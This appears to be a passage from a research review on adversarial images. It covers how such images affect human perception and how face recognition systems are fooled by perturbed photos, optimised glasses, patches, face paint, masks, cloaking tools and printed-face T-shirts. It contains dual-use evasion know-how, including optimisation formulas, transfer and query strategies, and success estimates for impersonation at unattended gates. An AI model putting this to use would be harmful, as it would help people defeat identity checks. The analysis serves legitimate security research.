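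Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why the images fooled people in a hurry but generally not people with plenty of time. Feedback within the brain might correct a false first impression, which would make people more robust than networks that process an image in a single pass. Or people with plenty of time might be just as easy to fool, but only with different images. An attack computed on networks can't show which explanation is right.

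### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people as long as they liked to look at each picture. In most of their eight online experiments, they told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess that name. Many of the pictures were "fooling" images, patterns that look like nothing in particular but a network confidently classifies as an object. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel. Others were photographs, handwritten digits or computer models of objects, altered to change a network's answer.

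In every experiment, at least 81 per cent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure says little about how often people agreed. In the experiments with 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, someone who matched the machine on only two pictures counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this method, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the machine. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people gave the machine's answer:

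| Pictures | Choice | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Same patterns | 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Patterns like television static | Which of eight pictures fits a label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
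| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

People agreed with the network more often than chance predicts, but none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with it on as many as half the pictures. Agreement also varied widely from picture to picture. One pattern that the network called a chain-link fence does look like one, but for 21 of the 48 patterns people agreed with the network no more often than chance predicts.

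Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, 200 people saw ten of the fooling patterns and chose between the network's label and three alternatives for each. For half of the participants, the alternatives were things that can share a feature with the pattern. For example, the network labelled a pattern with a bright orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can contain a similar curve. These participants agreed with the network on 28.5 per cent of pictures, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The other half saw random alternatives and agreed with the network on 49.8 per cent.

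The researchers chose the difficult alternatives by eye, and some may have suited the patterns better than the machine's own label. But the network chose from all of these labels and hundreds of others, and still gave its answer a confidence of more than 99 per cent. An orange curve lets people rule out a bagel but leaves several objects possible, whereas the network used it to select one object with near certainty.

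The choice of pictures mattered just as much. Dujmović and colleagues also tested other fooling patterns for the same ten categories, using the most recognisable pattern in each category for one set and the least recognisable for another. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second. A gap was to be expected, but it means that a researcher's selection of images can decide the result. They also generated new patterns resembling television static, and people did no better than chance with these, overall or on any single pattern. Using patterns on which at least nine of ten networks agreed did not help. With difficult alternatives, people again chose the networks' label less often than chance.

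Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people could decipher every adversarial image. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known altered photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, because the change is too faint for human eyes to see and sometimes for the screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could interpret and others that they couldn't, and networks also fail when an object merely changes colour or turns to an unusual angle, changes that anyone can see.

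There is still good evidence that people can guess the machine's answer for some images when the choice is limited, but guessing its answer is different from making its error. As Zhou and Firestone point out, people can think that something looks like a bagel without thinking that it is one, whereas a network has to choose a label. In the experiment with altered digits, the researchers removed the original digit from the answer choices because people would still have recognised it.

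### Small changes and unlimited time

The changes in these experiments were mostly easy to see. Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes of only 2 to 16 levels per pixel value, which are closer to those attackers use against networks. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and could look for as long as they wanted.

In the most informative version, neither picture showed the object participants were asked about. For example, the attack might have altered one copy of a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants sometimes had to say which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. For both questions, they tended to choose the copy altered towards the object they were asked about. If they had only been reacting to one copy being sharper or more distorted, they might have chosen that copy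 both times.

The tendency was weak. Averaged over all sizes of change, the 389 participants chose the copy that the attack predicted about 6 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With changes of at most 2 levels, they chose it 52 per cent of the time. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. If the attack determines the answer on a share *s* of trials and the rest are guesses, then

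$$\text{choice rate}=s+\frac{1-s}{2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=2\times\text{choice rate}-1$$

Under this simple model, the attack determined the answer on 4 per cent of trials for people and about 71 per cent for the network. A 4 per cent effect is too small to notice in one person but is statistically reliable across several hundred people making 96 choices each.

Even this comparison overstates how similar people are to networks, because the task removed every other reason to prefer one copy, so a very faint influence could affect the answers. In an ordinary classification task, people made relatively few errors even when pixel values changed by up to 16 levels. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They still saw the picture as an omelette, though they could respond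 to the change without being aware of it.

In a further experiment, participants compared perturbations made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, and more often chose the transformer version as the better example of the target. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edges between two pictures correlated weakly with people's choices (0.16). People may therefore be picking up faint traces of shape, even when the perturbation looks like noise.

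### Attacks made from robust networks

All these attacks were designed for networks and then tried on people. Nobody can compute an attack on a person directly, so Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks as a substitute in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. These networks resist many of the tiny changes that fool ordinary ones, so an attacker has to make changes that affect the picture's content more.

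The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal. The change to each picture had a Euclidean length of at most 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. With attacks made from a robust ResNet-50, about 90 per cent of people's answers did not match the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Attacks of the same size made from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect.

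The disruption was much the same at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the short exposure does not explain these results. The amount of change does not explain them either, because blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, did not make people choose that animal. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people needed a change roughly twice as large as a robust network did for the same level of disruption. The gap between people and machines is therefore much narrower when the machine is robust and the attack suits both.

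It is less clear that people were making an error. A length of 30 spread over the picture's 150,528 values amounts to a typical change of about 20 levels on the scale from 0 to 255:

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\times 255\approx 19.7$$

The attack can also concentrate the change in places where it will create a feature such as a beak or an eye. Gaziv and colleagues counted any answer other than the original animal as disrupted, but if most people see an altered dog as a bird, one could equally say that the attacker has drawn a bird. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping their changes small enough that people with unlimited time would usually still recognise the original object.

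People give the machine's answer most often when that answer reasonably describes the picture. Such a picture would not help someone who wants to fool software without a human observer noticing. Still, the experiment weakens the claim that human vision is stable against every moderate change. Earlier attacks may have failed partly because researchers computed them on networks that were poor substitutes for a person.

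### Pictures that only a network recognises

One can also look for large changes that a network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created model metamers, images that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. They began with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activations in a chosen layer matched those produced by a photograph. If *x* is the photograph and *A*ₖ(*x*) its activations in layer *k*, the search looks for an image *x′* that minimises

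$$\frac{\|A_k(x')-A_k(x)\|}{\|A_k(x)\|}$$

In these networks, everything after layer *k* depends only on that layer's activations. If two images produce closely matching activations at layer *k*, the network's final outputs for them will also be similar, however different the images look.

About 20 people took part in each visual experiment. They saw an image followed by noise and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They could recognise metamers from early layers, which resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last layers of standard networks, many of which looked like noise. The networks recognised these metamers about as well as the original photographs. This is the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described.

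Training a network on repainted photographs, which increases its shape bias, did not make its metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did help, although people still recognised metamers from the late layers less well than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers, so the benefit did not come from robustness alone.

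Feather and colleagues also found that when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, rather than something all machines ignore and people notice.

### Tests with faces

Comparable experiments with faces seem to be rare. One exception is *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), which altered human faces to look like monkey faces and vice versa. Online participants saw each picture for a second or slightly longer and had up to four seconds to say which species it showed.

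The researchers first attacked a group of 14 object networks that they had also trained to recognise the two kinds of face. The resulting images barely affected people, even at the largest change tested, an average squared change of 800 per pixel value (typically about 28 levels out of 255). The images also did not affect face-selective brain cells in two macaques.

The researchers got much better results with a network fitted to the responses of 22 face-selective cells in one of the monkeys. They altered human faces until the network predicted the pattern of cell responses that monkey faces produce. At the largest change, people classified 64 per cent of these human faces as monkeys. With blurring, random noise and other untargeted distortions of the same faces, the figure was at most 14 per cent.

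To succeed half the time, the best method needed an average squared change of 750 for people, while a direct attack on the networks needed only 2.1. These figures correspond to typical changes of about 27 and 1.4 pixel levels, a factor of 19. Part of the gap exists because the researchers could optimise the attack directly against the networks but had only an approximate model of human vision. Even so, the result agrees with the experiments on objects. Changes that completely fool a standard network have little effect on people, and it takes much larger ones to affect them.

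Telling a human from a monkey is also far easier than telling two strangers apart. Humans differ from monkeys in features that all human faces share, whereas face recognition software has to use the smaller differences between individuals. People already make many mistakes when they match photographs of strangers, so a perturbation aimed at identity might affect them more than one aimed at species, but the experiment by Yuan and colleagues can't show whether it does.

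People resisted attacks on pictures of cats, vases and omelettes, although they process objects less holistically than faces. Something other than holistic face perception must therefore have protected them, such as limited eyesight or what they have learned about how objects look.

Holistic perception might still give people extra protection with faces, but none of these experiments compared attacks on upright and inverted faces. Researchers could test this by altering one photograph in each pair so that software misses a match or reports a false one, then showing people the pairs upright and inverted and asking whether both photographs show the same person. They would also need a control with the perturbation flipped.

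## Laboratory attacks on face recognition

Pictures designed to fool networks had little effect on people in most of those experiments. Face recognition software is much easier to fool, at least in a laboratory where researchers choose the model, the lighting and the volunteers. Success also depends on the kind of attack. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, compares attacks by whether attackers change pixels or wear something, how much they know about the system, whether they want to avoid recognition or impersonate someone, and whether they need a separate pattern for each person.

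### Altered image files

An attacker who can submit an image file has the easiest task, because the software receives every pixel exactly as the attacker left it. Let *F* be the network that turns an image into an embedding, *x* the attacker's photograph, *r* the system's reference photograph of him, and *t* a photograph of the person he wants to pass for. He looks for a change δ within the perturbation budget ε that solves one of two problems:

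$$\text{dodging: }\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\cos\big(F(x+\delta),F(r)\big)\qquad\text{impersonation: }\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\cos\big(F(x+\delta),F(t)\big)$$

Neither formula uses anyone's name, so the attack can work on people who were absent from the network's training photographs.

Some researchers instead attack a classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of people. The dodger lowers the score for his own name, and the impersonator raises the score for another. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested such attacks on 20 of the celebrities whom the VGG-Face network could recognise. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and could alter the whole face, every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded. These attacks changed the pixel values by an average of only 1.7 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

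Sharif and colleagues thought that people probably couldn't see these changes, but did not test this. Kilany and Mahfouz define both dodging and impersonation as adding an imperceptible perturbation. The assumption that people can't see the changes is reasonable for an average change of 1.7 levels, since changes of about this size barely influenced people's choices in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. It is much less safe for larger changes.

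Many later methods make changes that are easy to see but look natural. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys 112 ways of concealing identity in images. It reports that faint pixel noise often looked unnatural and transferred poorly to other systems, so researchers turned to changes in make-up or general facial attributes. A viewer may notice eye shadow on the person in the picture but has no reason to suspect an attack.

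### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker usually can't inspect the network inside a real system. One option is to compute the change on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. How well this works depends on how similarly the two networks respond to each pixel. Let *g* be the gradient of the real network's similarity score, which lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel value, and let *h* be the same list for the substitute. If the attacker makes a small change of length ε in the best direction for the substitute, the real score shifts by about

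$$\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between *g* and *h*. A white-box attacker achieves the full ε‖*g*‖, because his φ is zero.

Suppose every gradient has length 1 and consists of two parts. One part, of length 0.3, is the same for all face networks, and the other is peculiar to each network and at right angles to all the others. The cosine for a single substitute is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the outsider achieves 9 per cent of the white-box effect. That sounds poor, but it is about 17 times what a random change of the same length would typically achieve on the ArcFace crop. Averaging the gradients of *k* substitutes cancels out some of what is peculiar to each:

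$$\cos\varphi=\frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.09+0.91/k}}$$

Using three substitutes raises the cosine to 0.14, and adding more can't raise it above 0.30. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why attackers often use several substitutes and still do worse than someone who knows the real network.

According to the theories discussed earlier, the shared part would come from non-robust features that face networks have in common, and the rest from quirks like those Nakkiran exploited. Wei and colleagues describe several ways to make an attack depend less on such quirks. One randomly switches off parts of the substitute during the search. Another allows only patterns that resemble real facial features, which different networks are more likely to treat alike.

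An attacker can also send altered images to the real system and use its results to improve them. Sharif and colleagues tried this on a commercial service they had trained to recognise ten people. The service returned only the three most likely names with a score for each, and they had no other information about the model. If the person they wanted to impersonate was not among the three, they first aimed for someone who was, then continued from there towards the target. They tested four pairs of people three times each, changing only the area of the image covered by a pair of glasses. Every attempt succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair.

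A query-based attack can work without a good substitute model, but it needs a system that reveals its scores and answers repeatedly. This experiment took few queries partly because the service had only ten people to choose from, which made the task easier. Dodging was so easy that glasses with random colours worked immediately on several images. Sharif and colleagues did not test the resulting patterns in front of a camera.

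### What a pattern must survive

An attacker facing a camera can change only what it photographs, not the pixels themselves. The resulting image also depends on head pose, distance, lighting, expression and the camera's processing. If the attacker prints a pattern on paper, the printer alters it before the camera photographs it. Sharif and colleagues printed a perturbation, scanned it and found an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, 13 times the average change that had fooled the network when applied directly to the image files.

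Random errors of that size don't necessarily stop an attack, because networks tolerate random noise well. But printers and cameras also distort patterns systematically. They can't reproduce some colours, they blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and they may lose very faint ones. Sharif and colleagues therefore designed their search to favour smooth patterns in printable colours.

Variation in pose and light requires a different remedy. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe expectation over transformation, introduced by Athalye and colleagues in 2018, as the standard approach to physical attacks. Instead of looking for the best pattern for one photograph, the search looks for a pattern *p* that works well on average over many simulated conditions:

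$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\cos\big(F(A_c(x,p)),F(r)\big)\Big]$$

Here *A*_c(*x*, *p*) is a picture of the attacker wearing the pattern under condition *c*, such as a particular angle and brightness, and *C* is the range of conditions the researchers expect.

For example, suppose the match threshold is 0.30 and there are ten equally likely conditions. One pattern lowers the similarity to 0.10 in one condition but only to 0.55 in the other nine, for an average of 0.505. Another lowers it to 0.25 in all ten. The first is better for a single image file, but the second has the lower average and prevents a match in every condition.

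The search accounts only for conditions that its designers include. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), a later study of glasses, tested this with changes in lighting. Across four networks, one wearer dodged recognition in an average of 88 per cent of pictures when the search took lighting into account, and 40 per cent when it did not. The comparison involved only one person, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), but Wei and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. Early patches lost much of their effect when photographed, and methods that simulate the camera's processing lose less.

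### Eyeglass frames

Accessories let an attacker use strong colours without painting his face. In the 2016 experiments, the glasses usually covered about 6 per cent of the image. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera, in a room without outside windows, keeping a neutral expression and moving their heads slightly. The white-box targets were two classifiers built from VGG-Face, one that recognised ten people and one that recognised 143.

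All three wearers dodged both classifiers in 80 to 100 per cent of the pictures. Impersonation was less reliable. Of the six attempts, two succeeded in every picture, two in 88 per cent and two in only 16 per cent, counting any picture in which the classifier ranked the target as the most likely name. When the classifier's confidence also had to pass a threshold, the first two attempts still succeeded in every picture, but the next two fell to 75 and 48 per cent, and the last two to zero.

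The ten-person classifier went on recognising one wearer in every picture, whatever pattern was on the standard frames. He dodged it only with larger frames, which covered 10 per cent of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the standard frames failed because he was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photographs. If so, the classifier had probably learned to treat any glasses as evidence that the wearer was him. Glasses can help to identify someone in such a small group, even though they are not part of the face.

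For the 2018 study, the researchers trained a network to generate eyeglass frames that looked real and fooled the face classifier. A second network learned to distinguish the generated frames from real ones, which pushed the first to make them more realistic. In white-box tests with three wearers and four classifiers, dodging succeeded in 97 per cent of video frames, compared with 67 per cent for the 2016 method, and impersonation in 68 per cent, compared with 31. However, the researchers tried 22 targets to obtain the 12 results in the impersonation average, replacing any target that proved too difficult. On average, only about 37 per cent of the video frames also passed the classifier's usual confidence threshold.

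Turning the head 10 degrees to the side roughly halved the odds of success against two of the classifiers. The attack's dependence on access to the classifier is a more important limit, because all of these figures for worn glasses come from systems that the researchers could inspect.

In 2016, the researchers did not ask people whether the frames looked natural, and they acknowledged that only a study with human participants could settle this. The 2018 work included such a study. Participants could tell patterns made in the 2016 style from real frames, so the original glasses were more conspicuous than their designers had hoped. Sharif and colleagues found that the generated frames were harder to tell from real ones, but they became more conspicuous when the attack also had to get past a detector for adversarial images, or when one generator had to produce frames for a large and varied group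 of people.

### Hats, make-up, masks and printed faces

Researchers soon tried other things people wear on their faces or heads. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a sticker for a hat, which has a larger surface than glasses, and an attack that generates eye shadow to match the wearer's face. It also describes medical bandages, which give the wearer an innocent reason to cover part of the face.

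The COVID-19 pandemic made face masks ordinary. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) put the same pattern on every wearer's fabric mask. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which the mask lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554 on a collection of celebrity photographs and cut a closed-circuit camera's identification rate to 3.34 per cent. A plain mask also hides the mouth and most of the nose, so the effect of the pattern is the difference between the results with a patterned mask and those with a plain one.

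A flat sticker doesn't follow the shape of a face, and software that checks for fakes may detect it. AT3D, a method from 2023, therefore produces a textured three-dimensional mesh that the attacker prints and wears on the face. The search adjusts the settings of a general model of human faces rather than each point of the mesh. Wei and colleagues credit the much smaller number of settings with better transfer to unknown systems. In physical tests, the meshes got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. These black-box results are broader than those for most other accessories.

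Other attacks use light and leave nothing on the face. *Invisible Mask* (2018) uses infrared light, which cameras can detect but people can't see. It claims that people nearby would not notice the attack, and reports a success rate of over 70 per cent in finding a suitable pattern on a large dataset. That figure is for patterns the equipment could produce in principle, not for attacks carried out in front of a camera. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century theatrical trick in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the audience's view. In the attack, the reflection appears between the camera and the face. It has a high success rate against five open-source models and gets past software meant to detect fake or blended faces.

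Attacks with make-up, masks and bandages aim to look ordinary, but Wei and colleagues find that researchers largely argue that they do rather than measure it. Researchers often report how much of the face a pattern covers or how smooth it is, but neither measures whether a guard would find the pattern suspicious.

### A forehead patch, face paint and a phone screen

Several recent experiments test transfer more directly. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a grey forehead patch without using any network's internals. Their search adds soft blobs to the patch at random and keeps whichever one most reduces the similarity between pictures of the same person. It needed about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model. The researchers then tested the unchanged patch on two other networks.

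The researchers compared the patch with two simpler ways of covering the forehead, a grey rectangle and another person's forehead. The table gives the percentage of pairs that fell below each network's match threshold when the researchers added the patch to image files from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection.

| What covers the forehead | ArcFace (%) | FaceNet (%) | SphereFace (%) |
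|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| Optimised patch | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |

The patch worked better on the two networks not used to design it than on ArcFace. Much of this apparent transfer may be due to the networks' general fragility. Another person's forehead, without any optimisation, already made FaceNet reject 68.2 per cent of the pairs. Optimising the patch added only 18 percentage points on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

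The search probably didn't find the best possible patch either. Allowing colour reduced its success from 80.7 to 70.1 per cent on ArcFace, and from 86.4 to 58.2 per cent on FaceNet. A search that allows colour can still produce a grey patch, so a perfect search would do at least as well on ArcFace with colour as without it.

Ten people then wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99 per cent. Kaznacheev and colleagues do not give error rates for the same people without a patch or with a plain one, so some of the errors may have had other causes. They describe the patch as conspicuous and expect that people would often notice it, but they did not ask anyone how it looked.

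Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted volunteers' faces with stripes or chevrons. These shapes are easy to paint, and the search for effective patterns only had to adjust their width, angle and colours. The researchers computed patterns on four networks and tested the most effective ones on those four and six others. In one case, a chevron pattern computed on the network TransFace reduced the accuracy of another, IResNet50, to 53.0 per cent, while the best one computed on IResNet50 itself reduced it only to 64.4 per cent. Both searches probably got stuck on imperfect patterns, and the one on TransFace happened to find a better one, so the result doesn't mean that knowing less about the target network is an advantage.

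Before painting anyone, the researchers had an image generator add the patterns to photographs. On these images, the best pattern reduced the ten networks' average accuracy to 26.2 per cent. On 20 real people, photographed in five poses and at two distances, the same pattern reduced average accuracy only from 99.5 to 80.2 per cent, and a random pattern reduced it to 94.9 per cent. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet fell to 48.7 per cent, but the three vision transformers all stayed above 90.

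The photographs of real people were of high quality, and the researchers took all of each person's photographs on the same day in the same light. Two such pictures already have a high similarity, so the paint can lower it considerably without taking it below the threshold. A stricter threshold or a worse photograph would make the same paint more effective. Several participants reported that their phones didn't recognise them while they were painted. The paint is conspicuous, though the researchers did not ask people to rate it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose it as protection against mass surveillance at protests or parades, but point out that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective.

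Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing its internals. They computed patterns on three substitute networks, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, by minimising the sum of the three similarity scores. Five volunteers then held a phone showing the pattern near their mouth, and each did 25 trials per method, for a total of 125 per method. The camera gave the wrong identity in 70 trials when the optimisation favoured smooth patterns, and in 60 when it did not. Patterns from three earlier methods, shown on the same screen, succeeded in 30 to 35 trials per method.

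The researchers say that patterns on a screen have the advantage of not needing to be smooth. The results don't support this, although a difference of 10 trials with only five people may be chance. They also report that the camera correctly detected people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen, but give no success rates for this comparison. Again, no one judged whether the volunteers looked suspicious. Although a phone is an ordinary object, holding one in front of one's mouth at a door is odd.

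A visible disguise is more likely to arouse suspicion at an airport, where staff may be watching, than at an unattended door. Such disguises provide little evidence about the limits of human eyesight, because an observer can see the glasses, patch or paint and usually still recognise the person. The observer may not realise, however, that the disguise is there to mislead a machine.

### Cloaked photographs

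Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, is meant to protect photographs that people put online. It slightly changes a user's photographs so that their embeddings move towards someone else's. If a company collects these "cloaked" photographs and trains a model on them, the model should learn to associate the user's name with the wrong features and so fail to recognise an ordinary photograph of the user. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish such poisoning attacks, which corrupt what a model learns, from evasion attacks on a trained model.

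LowKey, which Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues introduced in 2021, targets the stored reference photographs in a search database. The calculation is like the one for dodging, except that the user alters the reference *r* rather than the new photograph *x*. To protect the user permanently, the change must satisfy

$$\cos\big(F(r+\delta),F(x)\big)<\tau_F\quad\text{for every network }F\text{ that anyone later uses}$$

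where τ_F is the match threshold for that network. Someone who wears adversarial glasses only needs to fool today's system and can make a new pair when it changes. Someone who publishes a cloaked photograph can't take back the copies that others have downloaded.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both programs in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They found that a company could defeat the protection by waiting for better networks and running them on the old photographs. A company with access to the cloaking program could also train a network to recognise cloaked faces, or detect which photographs people had cloaked. In each case, the user cannot improve the cloak on pictures that the company already has.

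The failure also bears on the theories of adversarial examples. If a cloak altered only features that every accurate face network must use, it should keep working on later networks. But newer networks can recognize cloaked faces, which suggests that much of the cloak's effect depends on features or quirks specific to older networks.

### Can a small region override the rest of the face?

A pair of glasses that covers 6 per cent of an image can change the name a network gives, but the experiment with forehead patches suggests that ArcFace, at least, uses enough of the rest of the face to recognise a person even when the forehead is misleading. It still accepted nearly 98 per cent of the pairs when a grey rectangle covered the forehead, and about 94 per cent when the forehead belonged to someone else. Only a pattern optimised against the network usually prevented recognition.

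Even a network that adds up evidence from the whole face can fail in this way. Suppose the face contributes an arrow *f* of length 1 to the embedding, with a cosine of 0.60 to the reference, and the patch adds a second arrow. If the patch's arrow is at right angles to both *f* and the reference, and has length *k*, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

*k* has to be 1.73 to bring this down to a threshold of 0.30, so the patch must contribute far more than the face. But if the patch's arrow points directly away from the reference, a length of 0.35 is enough. The face's contribution is unchanged, but the patch cancels much of the part that identifies the person. An optimised patch can therefore succeed with about a fifth of the influence an arbitrary one would need.

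The same reasoning helps explain how the printed-style patch tested on FaceNet could make its wearer more similar to the target while he still matched himself. The patch added evidence for the target without removing much of the evidence for the wearer.

Networks differ in how much they depend on particular regions. FaceNet rejected most pairs in which one face had another person's forehead. This looks more like overreliance on one part, although people also see a new face when halves of two faces are joined. Removing the strip of the optimised patch just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the patch's effect on ArcFace, while removing the top made little difference. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that masking the eyebrows reduced a face network's accuracy more than masking any other feature. However, a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so the patch might also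 have changed how the network represented the uncovered eyebrows below.

People can also rely on a small region of the face. The forensic specialists Hahn and colleagues studied usually identified a person correctly from one or two uncovered regions. A person who sees a grey pattern on someone's forehead treats it as a sticker and judges the face around it, whereas the networks have no separate step for deciding whether something belongs to the face. Anything inside the crop can therefore contribute to the embedding.

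These attacks are therefore good evidence that networks use features that people would ignore, but not that they process faces piece by piece. In a holistic network, a patch might do even more damage by changing how the network represents the uncovered parts. Patterns that work on many different people, such as the one on the fabric masks, suggest that this interaction with the individual face is not essential. Researchers could measure the interaction by adding the same patch to a full face and to one with the other features blanked out, then comparing how far the embedding moves before the system scales it to a fixed length. If the patch's effect were additive, the two shifts would be the same.

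## Attacks and failures reported from systems in use

Researchers can tell whether a laboratory attack worked because they know who was in front of the camera, but the operator of a system in use usually doesn't. If an impostor gets through a gate, the system records an ordinary match with the person he was pretending to be. If someone evades a search, it records no match, just as it would for a person who wasn't in the database. Operators therefore learn mainly about failed attacks, and they may not want to publicise successful ones.

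Little is public even about how well these systems normally perform. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, cite two British police trials. In 2018, only 8 of the software's 42 reported matches were correct. In 2022, on a sunny day in London, the software identified 89 per cent of a group of known participants. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show the impressive improvement that Petrelli and colleagues describe. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the 2022 software had an estimated false-positive rate of 0.017 per cent. At these rates, if ten wanted people were among 100,000 passers-by, the software would find about nine of them and raise about 17 false alerts, so only about a third of its alerts would be correct. Neither trial tested deliberate deception.

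The real cases of deception that NIST and the trade press describe involve photographs blended from two people and video with a swapped face. None used an optimised pattern like those on the glasses and patches tested in laboratories. Crimes using such patterns could have gone unnoticed, but criminals also have little need for them, because a good picture of the target already has an embedding similar to the target's, while a pattern has to move the embedding of another face towards it.

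### Printed faces, masks and T-shirts

The simplest presentation attack is to hold a photograph of someone else up to the camera, or to play a video of them on a screen. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier laboratory results for such attacks. FaceNet accepted 99.8 per cent of them at a threshold that would let through one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers. An older algorithm accepted only 36.1 per cent, but it also rejected many genuine users. Silicone masks worked less well. Two commercial systems accepted 14 and 17 per cent of them on average.

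Ibsen and colleagues conclude that systems that are better at recognising genuine users are also more vulnerable to these attacks, which show the camera a picture of a face. That makes sense, because the software correctly identifies the face but wrongly treats the picture as a person in front of the camera. These attacks therefore reveal little about the fragile features that optimised patterns exploit.

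A T-shirt with a face printed on it is cheap, and the wearer can hide the face under a jacket until he reaches the camera. Ibsen and colleagues cite documents in which the EU border agency Frontex and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had already identified this risk. To test it, they printed 100 computer-generated faces on 100 white T-shirts. Eight volunteers wore the shirts in a bright room with a plain background. At least two people wore each shirt, each in eight poses, which produced 1,608 images.

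Three face detectors found the printed face in more than 99 per cent of images on average, in every pose. This is not the attack's success rate, because the camera also sees the wearer's own face:

| Wearer | Printed face detected (%) | Real face detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Face uncovered | 100 | 100 |
| Wearing a face mask | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Covering the face with the hands | 99.2 | 7.6 |

In a separate test, Ibsen and colleagues cropped the printed faces and gave them directly to ArcFace and a commercial system. At the same threshold of one false match in 1,000, ArcFace matched 98.9 per cent of them to the exact picture on the shirt, and the commercial system matched 99.6 per cent. When the reference was another generated picture of the same face, with a different age, pose, expression or lighting, the rates were 92.7 and 96.7 per cent.

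The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the whole attack would succeed, which the study did not measure. Suppose a gate uses RetinaFace, one of the three detectors, and continues only if it finds exactly one face. When the wearer covered his own face with his hands, RetinaFace found the printed face every time and missed the real face in 88 per cent of images. If ArcFace then matched 92.7 per cent of the printed faces, about 82 per cent of attempts would succeed. If the wearer left his face uncovered, no attempts would succeed. The attack is therefore much more plausible at an unattended gate than in front of an officer, who would see the traveller covering his face.

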